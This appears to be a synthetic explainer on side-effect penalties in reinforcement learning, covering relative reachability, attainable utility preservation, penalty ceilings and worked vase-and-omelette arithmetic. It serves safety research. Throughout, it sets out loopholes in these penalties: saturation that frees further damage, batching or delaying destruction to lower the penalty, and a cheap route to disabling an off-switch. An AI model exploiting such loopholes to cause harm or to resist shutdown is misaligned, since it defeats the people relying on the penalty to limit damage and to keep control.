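# Side-effect penalties with and without a ceiling: what further damage costs an AI agent

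## What a ceiling on a side-effect penalty is

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed its surroundings. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial which actions earn the most numerical reward. Rewards tend to cover the task and little else. A robot that earns points for delivering boxes earns the same points whether or not it knocks over a vase, so it has no reason to steer around the vase. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent's objective does not require. A penalty lowers the agent's reward for such disruptions without anyone having to list them all beforehand.

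Amodei and colleagues named side effects as an open safety problem in 2016. *HarvestBench* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals, traces the work that followed, from a suite of small grid worlds in 2017 to later penalties based on what the agent can still reach or achieve. Most of those penalties date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers tested them in small simulated worlds.

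Some side-effect penalties have a maximum value, called the ceiling. Once an agent's penalty reaches the ceiling, further damage does not increase it.

### Reward minus penalty

At every time step the agent finds the world in some state (where things are, which of them are whole) and picks an action, which leads to another state. In the grid-world experiments of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the agent's total reward for a step is

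r − β·d(s, b)

Here r is the task reward and s is the current state. The baseline b is the state the designer compares s to, and the deviation measure d is the formula that turns their difference into a number. The penalty weight β sets how much one unit of penalty counts against one unit of task reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write λ for the weight and argue that this form covers most proposals in the literature, so the baseline, deviation measure and weight can be discussed separately.

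The simplest baseline is the starting state. Another is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a baseline is a reference point for measuring change, not a judgment of how well the agent performs.

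The penalty's weight converts units, since a deviation measure may count lost states or kilograms of waste while the task reward counts deliveries. It also sets the trade-off between avoiding side effects and completing the task. As Lindner and colleagues explain, a weight that is too small leaves the side effects in place, and one that is too large stops the agent from doing its work. A designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps can jump from an idle agent to an unsafe one. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) shows the trade-off in language-model agents that could grant one another favors, some of them harmful to an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the harm rate among these "trap" favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) went to the extreme of training agents on a penalty with no task reward, and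 task success fell to zero in every run.

### The vase and the omelette

Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show what the subtraction is for. In one, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot can go around the vase, which takes a little longer. In the other, a robot has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both robots would by default do something irreversible, but the designer wants to discourage only breaking the vase.

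A flat prohibition cannot protect the vase and still allow the omelette. If the agent must never make the starting state unreachable, it may not make an omelette, however much anyone wants one. Subtracting a penalty can achieve both, provided that the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the value of the omelette.

It helps to put this in terms of total damage. Let h be the damage so far in whole units, say broken objects, and let P(h) be the value of the deviation measure at that damage. The marginal cost of harm is then

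β[P(h+1) − P(h)]

which is the increase in weighted penalty from one more unit. The agent does the extra damage when the task gain from it exceeds this amount. That is arithmetic on the reward formula and assumes an agent that optimizes competently. It also squeezes all damage into one number, which is crude (a vase and a cat do not add up), though good enough for finding out where a penalty goes flat.

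Now suppose the deviation measure is 0 while the robot can still restore the kitchen to its starting state and 1 once it can't. The omelette is worth 50 points, the weight is 5, and a wine glass stands on the counter where the robot would put the pan. Moving the glass aside would take time worth 0.1 points. (The numbers are invented.) Breaking the first egg raises the measure from 0 to 1 and subtracts 5 points, so the robot still cooks, as it should. But the measure is then already at 1, so smashing the glass adds a penalty of 5 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the robot smashes it to save 0.1 points.

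No penalty weight makes this robot cook an omelette and leave the glass whole. At a weight of 49, it still cooks and smashes the glass, because breaking the glass adds zero to the penalty whatever the weight. Above 50, it stops cooking.

Krakovna pointed out in 2018, using the omelette example, that once the task has left the agent unable to restore the starting state, further irreversible actions go unpenalized. She called this a "what the hell effect". Such an agent is effectively without a side-effect penalty for any additional damage. Turner and colleagues quote Amodei and colleagues' warning that agents without a penalty may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in the task.

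Planning ahead does not help either. If the largest value of the penalty is M, any amount of damage lowers the agent's score by at most βM, so a plan that gains more than βM on the task is worth carrying out no matter how much it destroys.

A small experiment by Krakovna and colleagues supports the argument. They placed an agent in a grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the short path, it pushes the box into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it. On a detour, it pushes the box sideways to a spot where the box can still be moved. The task reward is 45 for the short path and 43 for the detour. A score hidden from the agent also subtracts 10 points if the box is in the corner, which leaves the short path with 35 and the detour with 43.

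One of the penalties tested was a "reset" penalty, equal to one minus the value of the best policy for getting back to the starting state. Once the box has moved in any direction, the agent and the box cannot both return to their original places, so this penalty is at its maximum on either path. At low weights the agent always cornered the box, because that path is two moves shorter. Above a certain threshold its performance did not settle within 20,000 episodes, and no weight produced the detour. Relative reachability, which adds up the agent's losses over all states instead of considering only one, produced the detour at every weight from 0.05 to 2. This is a single toy world with penalties computed from full knowledge of it, so it would be rash to read much into the exact range of weights. The reset penalty's failure is a more reliable result, since it follows from the formula.

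### Truncated, clipped and otherwise bounded

Flat stretches turn up in penalties for several reasons, and the vocabulary invites confusion.

A truncated penalty cannot fall below zero. Relative reachability, for example, contains a term of the form max(·, 0), which counts a state that has become harder to reach and ignores one that has become easier to reach. This truncation penalizes only losses, but it doesn't limit how large the penalty for a loss can be. The robot benchmark in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a simpler example. Its penalty is max(0, R − distance), where distance is measured from the robot to a hazard's center, so the penalty is zero outside the radius R and grows as the robot moves from there toward the center.

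Truncation can still leave some damage with a penalty of zero. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car, which would crash if the agent did nothing. If the baseline is that crash, spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The problem comes from the baseline rather than a ceiling, so the remedy is a better baseline.

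A clipped penalty has a fixed maximum, which is a ceiling in the full sense. The same 2024 benchmark gives a robot a cost of exactly 1 for touching a pillar, whether it brushes the pillar or rams it. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the cost is 1 when a robot exceeds its speed limit and 0 otherwise, so a robot slightly over the limit could double its speed without raising that cost. Both kinds of cost are still in use. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of simulated robots, combines flat costs for speeding or leaving a permitted region with a height cost that grows as the robot rises above a threshold. Most of the methods tested in the paper keep total cost under a set limit, but one subtracts the cost from the reward, and the marginal-cost rule applies unchanged to that method.

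Whether clipping a penalty puts a ceiling on it depends on what counts as a unit of damage. The speeding robot is penalized again at every time step, so its total penalty grows with the duration of the offence but not with its severity. Li and Shi's method works the same way, giving a language-model agent a fixed penalty λ for each forbidden action, such as a shell command that deletes files or drops a database. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the penalty lowered harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, though task success was very low both with the penalty (about 10%) and without it (about 12%). Under the rule as stated, each destructive command adds another λ, so the penalty grows linearly with the number of commands, but within a single command it reaches its ceiling at the first lost file.

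Other penalties approach a maximum without reaching it. Krakovna and colleagues also define a discounted version of reachability, in which a state that takes N steps to reach counts as γ^N, with γ slightly below 1. The penalty for damage that the agent could repair in N steps is then 1 − γ^N. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.10 for ten steps of repair work, 0.63 for a hundred and 0.993 for five hundred. It stays below 1 as long as repair is possible. The first step of repair work adds 0.01 to the penalty, but the step after the five hundredth adds less than 0.0001. Each further step always adds something, but eventually so little that saving a fraction of a second is enough to outweigh it. A penalty of either kind is "saturated" when it no longer rises, or hardly rises, as damage increases.

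The last kind of penalty has a maximum that nobody deliberately set. The hazard cost above cannot exceed R, its value when the robot is at the center. A penalty of one point per broken vase cannot exceed ten points in a room with ten vases, but the agent reaches that maximum only when every vase is broken, and each vase it breaks until then adds a full point. The right test is therefore whether a penalty stops rising while the agent can still do more damage, not whether the penalty is bounded.

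### How an agent comes to stand at the ceiling

Sometimes the task requires the damage. The standard example is making an omelette, which means breaking eggs, and the box in the grid world is an example that has been tested. This case is the most troublesome for a designer, because the agent does nothing wrong by causing the damage and will cause it on every run.

An accident can have the same effect. Krakovna and colleagues describe a world with two vases in which the agent's task is to do nothing. If the agent breaks one anyway, and the penalty is at its maximum for one broken vase or two, it has no incentive to spare the other. Such accidents are routine in training, where agents deliberately try random actions. Turner and colleagues' learning agents explored at random for 4,000 episodes and kept some random exploration for the next 2,000. After breaking a vase, a robot in somebody's house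 can't start a new episode with the vase restored, as it could in a simulator. It will act on whatever it has learned about the state "one vase already broken".

Events the agent did not cause can also bring the penalty to its ceiling, depending on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues built a world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it. If the baseline is the starting state, the meal makes that state unreachable, so a penalty for losing access to it reaches its maximum even if the agent has done nothing. After that, the agent's own damage adds nothing to the penalty. Before the meal, the same penalty gives the agent a reason to prevent it, and the agents with a starting-state baseline did take the dish off the belt, though they got no reward for doing so. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the meal adds no penalty,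 because the sushi is eaten in that case too. Agents with this baseline left the dish alone, except in a small fraction of episodes in which an agent pushed it off by mistake and then had no incentive to put it back.

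## Working out how penalties grow with damage

The deviation measure mostly determines how quickly a penalty approaches its ceiling. Work on side effects often uses three measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. Each quantifies what the agent can no longer do. For a small example, a designer can calculate by hand how much further damage adds to the penalty under each measure.

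### The formulas

All three build on reachability, meaning how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a revised version of the paper that introduced relative reachability, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

A policy π is a rule that determines the agent's action in each state. N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under that policy, and E is the average over chance events. As before, the discount factor γ makes distant states count for less. Because of the maximum, the formula uses the best policy for getting to y. If there is no route, N is infinite and the reachability is 0.

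When γ is 1, the distance to y no longer affects reachability, which is then the highest probability of ever arriving at y. In a world without chance, this probability is 1 if a route exists and 0 otherwise.

Unreachability is one minus the reachability of the baseline b from the current state s:

d(s, b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

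S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x in S. Each term is the reachability that x has lost compared with the baseline, or zero if it has lost none.

The comparison is made state by state, so the agent is penalized for losing one option even if it gains another. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world with two vases. Suppose vase 2 is broken in the baseline, but the agent has broken vase 1 instead. The agent has as many options as in the baseline, but it can no longer reach the state in which only vase 1 is intact, so the penalty is 1/4. A measure that only counted options would give a penalty of 0. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar objection to penalizing a loss of empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future, because an agent could replace one option with another without losing empowerment.

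The attainable utility measure replaces states with goals:

d(s, b) = (1/K) Σ |V_k(b) − V_k(s)|

The designer supplies K auxiliary reward functions, which can be unrelated to the task. V_k(s) is the attainable utility for the k-th of them, the largest discounted total of that reward the agent could collect starting from s. The penalty takes the absolute value of the change, so gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to earn almost any reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this.

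Their own formula compares an action a with doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences without averaging:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, ∅)|

Q_k(s, a) is the highest total of reward k the agent can get after taking action a in state s. Summing over the K rewards instead of averaging them multiplies the result by K, which a smaller penalty weight can undo. Turner and colleagues then divide the sum by a scaling term, which introduces a separate ceiling. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the sum unscaled and replace the Q_k with scores from smaller models or other evaluators.

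Relative reachability and attainable utility are both cases of one template, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

d(s, b) = Σ w_x f(V_x(b) − V_x(s))

Here x ranges over sources of value (states for relative reachability, reward functions for attainable utility), w_x is the weight on each source, and f either ignores gains or takes the absolute value. The attainable utility measure becomes relative reachability if each state has one auxiliary reward function that gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect each reward only once.

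### One vase or a hundred

The unreachability formula explains the smashed glass in the omelette example. After any permanent damage, N is infinite, so R is 0 and the penalty is 1. R cannot fall any further, so an agent that breaks a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as an agent that breaks one. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity.

Discounting doesn't fix the problem, because γ^N is 0 when N is infinite, whatever the discount factor γ. Changing the baseline doesn't fix it either. The paper attributes the problem to the deviation measure, and in its box-world experiments unreachability failed under all three baselines tested.

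The argument holds only if the damage is certain to be irreversible. Suppose that gluing a broken vase can be tried once per vase and works three times in ten. Undiscounted unreachability is then 0.7 after one break, 0.91 after two and 0.973 after three, so each break still raises it, but by less each time.

Relative reachability was meant to remove the fault. In her 2018 post for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna reasoned that every irreversible action cuts off more of the state space, so the penalty rises accordingly. She is right that the penalty rises, but her reasoning doesn't settle how much each action adds.

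### Three vases, eight configurations

Suppose a room has three vases, each either intact or permanently broken, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations. The calculation ignores the agent's position and discounting, and applies the penalty once, comparing the final state with the starting state, in which all three vases are intact. Neither Krakovna's group nor Turner's works through this example, so the numbers below come from applying their formulas to it.

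With three vases intact, the agent can reach all eight configurations, since it can break or spare each vase. With two intact it can reach four, with one it can reach two, and with none it can reach only the configuration it is in.

Under unreachability the first break takes the penalty from 0 to 1 and the other two add nothing.

Under relative reachability, the penalty is the share of the eight configurations that the agent can no longer reach. That share is 4/8 after one break, 6/8 after two and 7/8 after three, so the successive breaks add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the penalty. The two-vase example in Krakovna and colleagues' appendix also gives 1/2 for the first break.

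Attainable utility needs a choice of auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, so let each configuration have an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let the value of a state be the reward of the best configuration still reachable from it. (An agent with almost no discounting would go to that configuration and stay there, so its average reward per step would be close to this value.) The average value of a state is then the expected maximum of m random draws, where m is the number of reachable configurations. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives this as 1/2 for one draw and 2/3 for two, and the general rule is m/(m + 1). With eight, four, two and one configurations within reach, the average value is 8/9, 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2, so the three breaks lower it by about 0.089, 0.133 and 0.167.

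| Break | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vase | 1 | 0.5 | 0.089 |
| Second vase | 0 | 0.25 | 0.133 |
| Third vase | 0 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| All three | 1 | 0.875 | 0.389 |

The relative reachability penalty grows as the agent breaks more vases, but each vase adds half as much as the one before. With the random-reward measure, later breaks add more to the penalty than earlier ones.

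The two measures are built from the same lost options, but they disagree because they measure the loss differently. Each break removes half of the remaining configurations. Relative reachability counts the configurations removed, and there are fewer to remove each time. Under random rewards, each break removes the best remaining configuration for about half of the reward functions, and the loss for those functions depends on how good the next best is. When four configurations remain after a break, the next best is usually decent, and the average drop for an affected function is 0.18, compared with 0.33 when only one remains.

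The pattern is more extreme in rooms with more vases. Under relative reachability, the n-th break adds 1/2^n to the penalty however many vases there are, so the tenth adds 1/1024, or about 0.001. The measure was introduced to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, but the penalty for a hundred is just under 1, about twice the 0.5 for one.

Random rewards have the opposite problem. The agent has to do a great deal of damage before the penalty becomes substantial. Breaking the last vase always adds 1/6 to the penalty, and breaking the one before it adds 2/15, but breaking the first of ten adds only about 0.001, and breaking the first of a hundred adds almost nothing.

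### A gain of 1.5 points per vase

Now suppose that all three agents have a penalty weight β of 10 and that each vase an agent breaks saves time worth 1.5 points. A forced break is one that has already happened, so the agent decides only about the remaining vases.

| | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost of the three breaks | 10, 0, 0 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0.89, 1.33, 1.67 |
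| From a fresh start | breaks none | breaks none | breaks two |
| After one forced break | breaks both others | breaks none | breaks one more |
| After two forced breaks | breaks the third | breaks the third | spares the third |

When all three vases are intact, the unreachability agent leaves them alone, because breaking them would gain it at most 4.5 and bring a penalty of 10. The relative reachability agent also leaves them alone, since its penalty for breaking all three would be 8.75. After two forced breaks, both agents smash the last vase, because doing so adds nothing to the unreachability agent's penalty and only 1.25 to the relative reachability agent's.

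A designer who tested only from a fresh start would accept these two agents and reject the one with random rewards, because it immediately breaks two vases. But after two forced breaks, the random-reward agent is the only one that leaves the last vase intact.

The comparison is a little unfair to attainable utility, because its penalty for wrecking the whole room is only 0.389. At a weight of 17, breaking the first, second and third vases adds 1.51, 2.27 and 2.83 to the weighted penalty, and the agent spares every vase from every starting point. Relative reachability needs a weight above 12 to protect the third vase, and unreachability doesn't protect it at any weight.

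Raising the weight works less well when the room has more vases. Under relative reachability, the penalty for breaking the last of ten vases exceeds 1.5 points only if the weight is above 1,536, and the penalty for the first break is then more than 768 points. A penalty that large would rule out nearly any task that requires breaking something. With random rewards, protecting the first of ten vases takes a weight of about 1,540, and the penalty for breaking the last is then about 257 points.

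Checking only the next vase can miss an agent's incentive to break them all. With β at 10 and seven intact vases in the room, the relative reachability agent loses a net 3.5 points by breaking one. Breaking all seven earns it 10.5 points, more than the penalty of 9.92. If it plans ahead, it will therefore break them all, and so will an unreachability agent that plans ahead, since its penalty is 10.

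### The assumptions behind the numbers

The halving occurs because the vases are independent and the state space contains every combination of them, so each irreversible loss halves the number of combinations left. Damage to a single object can behave differently. For example, a tank holding ten litres of paint that can only drain, a litre at a time, has eleven possible levels. Each lost litre removes one of them, so the relative reachability penalty grows by 1/11 for every litre, including the last.

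If a vase stands beside the tank, breaking it halves the penalty per litre from 1/11 to 1/22. Under a fixed baseline, every separate thing the agent destroys halves the penalty for destroying anything else, even when the job requires the destruction. A robot that breaks three eggs for an omelette reduces the penalty for then breaking a vase from 1/2 to 1/16.

Leaving out the agent's position does not affect relative reachability, provided the agent can walk anywhere. Including 25 squares to stand on multiplies both the total number of states and the number within reach by 25, so the reachable shares stay the same. The random-reward measure does change if every combination of position and vases has its own reward. The penalties become 0.005, 0.010 and 0.019, so they now roughly double with each vase, but they are so small that the weight would have to be many times larger.

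Discounting matters little here. If γ is 0.99 and each break takes one step, relative reachability charges 0.495, 0.246 and 0.123.

How the penalty is applied matters more. The reward formula of Krakovna and colleagues applies it at every step, so with a fixed baseline, breaking something early leads to a larger total penalty than breaking it late. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the comparison state moves along with the agent, and past damage affects the penalty differently.

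The figures for attainable utility are averages over infinitely many random reward functions. Turner and colleagues used 30 by default and found that five were enough to produce careful behavior in one of their grid worlds. With 30, the standard error in the three-vase room is about 0.025 for the penalty added by the first vase and 0.043 for the third, so an occasional draw of reward functions will reverse the order of the penalties. With five, the errors are more than twice as large, and it would be unwise to count on each further vase adding a larger penalty for any particular agent.

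A related problem affects relative reachability when there are too many states to list. The exact measure compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond grid worlds, so they suggest using a set of representative states instead. Lindner and colleagues note that practical versions of attainable utility also use reachability tasks, which amount to a sample of relative reachability. Suppose a designer samples 30 configurations at random from a room with a hundred vases. Each break makes, on average, half of the configurations that are still reachable unreachable. After five breaks, fewer than one is left on average, and after eight, the chance that any remain is below 12%. Once none remain, further breaks add nothing to the penalty, though more than ninety vases are probably still intact. The full measure would keep adding tiny amounts.

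Finally, the example treats a configuration as either reachable or not. Because an agent in a large state space may never reach an exact state, Krakovna and colleagues also define a version that gives partial credit for getting close. If the nearest state the agent can reach lies at distance δ from the target, the undiscounted reachability is e^(−δ) instead of 0. This also changes the shape of the penalty. If each vase that differs adds 1 to the distance, the relative reachability penalty rises by 0.32, 0.22 and 0.15 for the first, second and third broken vases. Even the unreachability penalty now responds to magnitude, rising by 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09. If each vase adds only 0.1, the relative reachability penalty rises by 0.048, 0.045 and 0.043, which is close to a flat rate per vase. The designer's choice of distance unit therefore determines how soon the penalty saturates.

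### Putting weights on states

Relative reachability as published gives all states the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people value some states much more than others, and suggest multiplying each term by a weight w_s, which a system could learn from human feedback:

d(s, b) = Σ w_x max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the three-vase room, the weights can change how the penalty grows as vases break. With all the weight on the starting configuration, the formula reduces to unreachability, so the first break adds 1 to the penalty and the next two add 0. Suppose instead that each of the three configurations with exactly one vase intact has a weight of 1/3. The agent can reach the configuration "only vase 2 intact" as long as vase 2 is whole, whatever has happened to the others. Each break therefore makes one of these configurations unreachable and adds 1/3 to the penalty.

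In a room with ten vases, the same scheme adds 1/10 to the penalty for each broken vase, so a penalty weight just above 15 outweighs a gain of 1.5 points from breaking any one of them. With equal weights on all configurations, the penalty weight had to be 1,536.

If no weight is negative and damage is permanent, as it is here, no choice of weights can increase the penalty for breaking a given vase once others are broken. Breaking the vase makes every still-reachable configuration that includes it unreachable, and earlier breaks can only have shrunk that set. At best, therefore, relative reachability gives a constant penalty per vase in this room.

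Auxiliary reward functions have no such limit. A single function that pays 1 while at least one vase is intact gives costs of 0, 0 and 1. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna mentions that one can measure the reachability of sets of states as well as single states, and "at least one vase intact" is such a set. The choice of reward functions alone can thus produce every pattern seen so far:

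| Auxiliary reward functions | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, paying 1 if all three vases are intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight, each paying 1 in one configuration | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Three, each paying 1 if a particular vase is intact | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Many, with random rewards | 0.089 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| One, paying 1 if any vase is intact | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Which row is right depends on what people value. If two of the vases are a matching pair worth little apart, the second break does less harm than the first, so the marginal penalty should fall. If the vases are the last three of their kind, a rising marginal penalty makes more sense. Weighting all states equally is a problem because it makes the marginal penalty fall without anyone having decided that it should.

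Weights also have to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized by the mass of waste it releases. One reaction yields a little toxic waste and another yields more waste that is harmless, so the toxic reaction gets the smaller penalty. Adjusting the penalty weight can shut the plant down or let it pollute, but it cannot make the controller prefer the harmless reaction. For that, the designer must assign different values to different kinds of waste. Lindner and colleagues regard specifying these values as an open problem, because a designer can get them wrong just as easily as the task reward.

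Krakovna concedes much of this on AXRP. She doubts that a measure can be useful if it ignores what humans want, and says that weighting the reachable options is one way to include human preferences. One could object that a designer who must learn human preferences anyway might as well learn all of them and drop the penalty. She answers, without much certainty, that a separate impact penalty would be easier to inspect than a single learned reward covering everything.

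Some harms incur no penalty, whatever weights the designer chooses. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation and a related method protect the agent's own options. Suppose a robot locks a woman out of her garden and keeps the key. The robot can open the door, so it can still reach every state it could reach before. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of zero for locking her out, however much weight the designer puts on the states in which she is in her garden.

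## Finding the ceilings that scaling and clipping add

Designers seldom subtract a deviation measure's raw output from the agent's reward. Some divide it by a reference quantity so that one penalty weight suits many worlds. Others cap it or reduce it to a yes/no signal. Any of these steps can put a ceiling on a penalty that would otherwise keep rising, often in code that nobody thinks of as part of the penalty.

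### Dividing by what the agent could have had

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the method built on the attainable utility measure. Turner and colleagues define the agent's reward for taking action a in state s as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward and λ the penalty weight. PENALTY is the unscaled sum of changes in the attainable utilities Q_k. The new part is

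SCALE(s) = Σ Q_k(s, ∅)

which is the total attainable utility the agent has if it does nothing for a step. After the division, the penalty measures a proportion. An action that lowers the total from 100 to 90 costs 0.1λ, and so does one that lowers it from 10 to 9.

The penalty is divided by SCALE because the size of an attainable utility means nothing by itself. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 1,000 doesn't change the best way to pursue each of them, but it makes the unscaled penalty 1,000 times larger, so a λ that worked before would now paralyze the agent. Division cancels this factor, but Turner and colleagues claim only rough invariance. In a world that never ends, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward also leaves the best policies unchanged. With their default discount factor of 0.996, however, it adds 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 to every attainable utility. This raises SCALE but not PENALTY,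 so the same damage is penalized less.

They also allow dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, an idea related to the "impact unit" in Turner's 2018 proposal. If the mild action has a penalty of 1 and the total attainable utility is 100, the penalty for losing everything is 100λ with this divisor and only λ with SCALE.

### Losses stop at λ and gains do not

The ceiling follows from the formula in two lines. Suppose an action raises none of the attainable utilities. Then

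PENALTY(s, a) = SCALE(s) − Σ Q_k(s, a)

SCALE requires auxiliary rewards that are never negative, so the last sum can't fall below zero and PENALTY can't exceed SCALE. An action that only destroys therefore reduces the agent's reward by at most λ.

The true maximum is often lower. In the room with three vases and random auxiliary rewards, the average attainable utility was 8/9 with every vase intact and 1/2 with every vase broken. The second average is above zero because a random reward function gives some reward even when every vase is broken. The penalty for breaking all three at once is therefore λ(8/9 − 1/2)/(8/9) ≈ 0.44λ. With a hundred vases, the penalty for breaking them all at once is just under 0.5λ.

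Up to this point, the penalty for a single action is proportional to the attainable utility it removes. If an action already removes half of the total, removing the other half as well would double the penalty. The penalty therefore stops growing only when no measurable utility is left to remove, whereas a penalty based on unreachability stops growing earlier.

The formula sets no such limit for gains. If doing nothing would leave the agent with an attainable utility of 25 and an action raises it to 100, the penalty is λ(100 − 25)/25 = 3λ. The penalty for a given gain grows as the utility under inaction shrinks, which can work against the designer. If a fire is about to destroy a workshop and leave the agent with an attainable utility of 2, and shutting a door would keep it at 100, the penalty for shutting the door is 49λ, while the penalty for burning the workshop down would have been at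 most λ.

(Gains aren't literally unlimited. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.996, no single attainable utility can exceed 250.)

Some large gains still incur only a small penalty because the comparison covers only one step. Turner and colleagues give an example with a single auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. The designers will shut the agent down unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Disabling it immediately changes the attainable utility only from 249 to 250, since an agent that idles now can still disable the switch on its next move. PENALTY is 1, and the scaled penalty is λ/249. They suggest comparing simulated futures several steps long, which would show the difference between staying on and being shut down.

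### The last action of an episode

In most of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can earn no auxiliary reward after that, so every Q_k(s, a) is zero and PENALTY equals SCALE. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore always exactly λ. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the net reward is 1 − λ, and they report that an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

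The paper doesn't discuss what else the final action might destroy, but under its formula, extra damage can't lower any Q_k if they are all already zero. At the default λ of 0.67, an agent gets 0.33 for stepping onto the goal, whether or not that step also crushes a crate of glass. If the agent could avoid the crate by taking one more move and approaching from another side, discounting would reduce the 0.33 by about 0.001, so it crushes the crate. Crushing the crate with an earlier action would have carried a penalty, so the agent also has a reason to delay destructive actions until the end.

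In the room with a hundred vases, finishing costs about twice as much as breaking every vase in one earlier action.

This also ties the ceiling to the task. For the agent to finish at all, λ has to stay below the reward for finishing, and so the penalty for any single destructive action stays below that reward too. At λ = 0.67, suppose the only route to the goal requires an action that destroys a fraction f of the agent's attainable utility. The agent pays 0.67f for the damage and 0.67 for finishing, and earns 1. It goes ahead whenever f is below about 0.49. (The calculation leaves out discounting and the small penalties for ordinary moves.)

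A designer can remove the end-of-episode effect by letting the simulated world keep running after the agent reaches the goal. The agent is then penalized for reaching the goal only to the extent that doing so changes what it can do afterwards.

### Cheaper by the batch

SCALE is recalculated at every step from the utility the agent can still attain, so the penalty for a loss depends on how the agent divides it up. Suppose an agent's total attainable utility falls from 100 to 25, and idling would leave the total unchanged at each step. The penalty is λ(75/100) = 0.75λ if the loss happens in a single action. If it happens in two halvings, the penalty is λ(50/100 + 25/50) = λ, a third more for the same result.

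The direction of the change matters as well:

| How the agent makes the change | Loss, from 100 to 25 | Gain, from 25 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.75λ | 3λ |
| Two actions, each halving or doubling | 1λ | 2λ |
| 75 actions, each moving by 1 | 1.37λ | 1.40λ |

As the steps get smaller, both columns approach λ ln 4, or about 1.39λ. The total penalty for a loss is smallest when it happens in one step, whereas the total penalty for a gain is smallest when it is spread over many small steps. These figures don't appear in the AUP paper. They come from putting numbers into its formula, without discounting between steps.

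The same happens on a smaller scale with the vases. Breaking them one at a time brings penalties of 0.10λ, 0.17λ and 0.25λ, a total of 0.52λ, while breaking all three together brings 0.44λ. A robot that has to clear a shelf of china therefore has some reason to tip the shelf over instead of dropping the pieces one by one. The gap grows with the scale of the destruction. Each halving adds λ/2 however little remains, so the total penalty for a series of halvings has no upper limit, while the penalty for destroying everything in one action is λ.

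By the same arithmetic, repair is heavily penalized. An agent that loses 75 of its 100 in one action incurs a penalty of 0.75λ, and if it could restore them in one action, it would incur another 3λ. A designer who hopes a scaled penalty will encourage an agent to clean up after itself should first check how much it penalizes repair.

The ceiling applies to each action separately, so later damage is still penalized. The penalty per unit lost even rises, because SCALE shrinks as damage accumulates. Losing one unit out of 100 incurs a penalty of 0.01λ, while losing one out of 25 incurs 0.04λ.

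### Turner's later variant

Turner later proposed a version of AUP that replaces the separate auxiliary functions with the agent's own task reward. He argued that an agent gains power mainly to do better at its own task, so penalizing growth in that ability leaves it fewer loopholes. But the old divisor, the agent's attainable utility under inaction, is larger for an agent that is already powerful, so a powerful agent is penalized less than a weak one for a gain of the same size.

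Turner therefore changed the divisor to the amount the agent loses by idling for one step. The penalty becomes

λ · max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V is the best expected return on the agent's own task from a given state. The numerator compares V after the action with V after doing nothing, and counts only increases. If doing nothing is already the best choice, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

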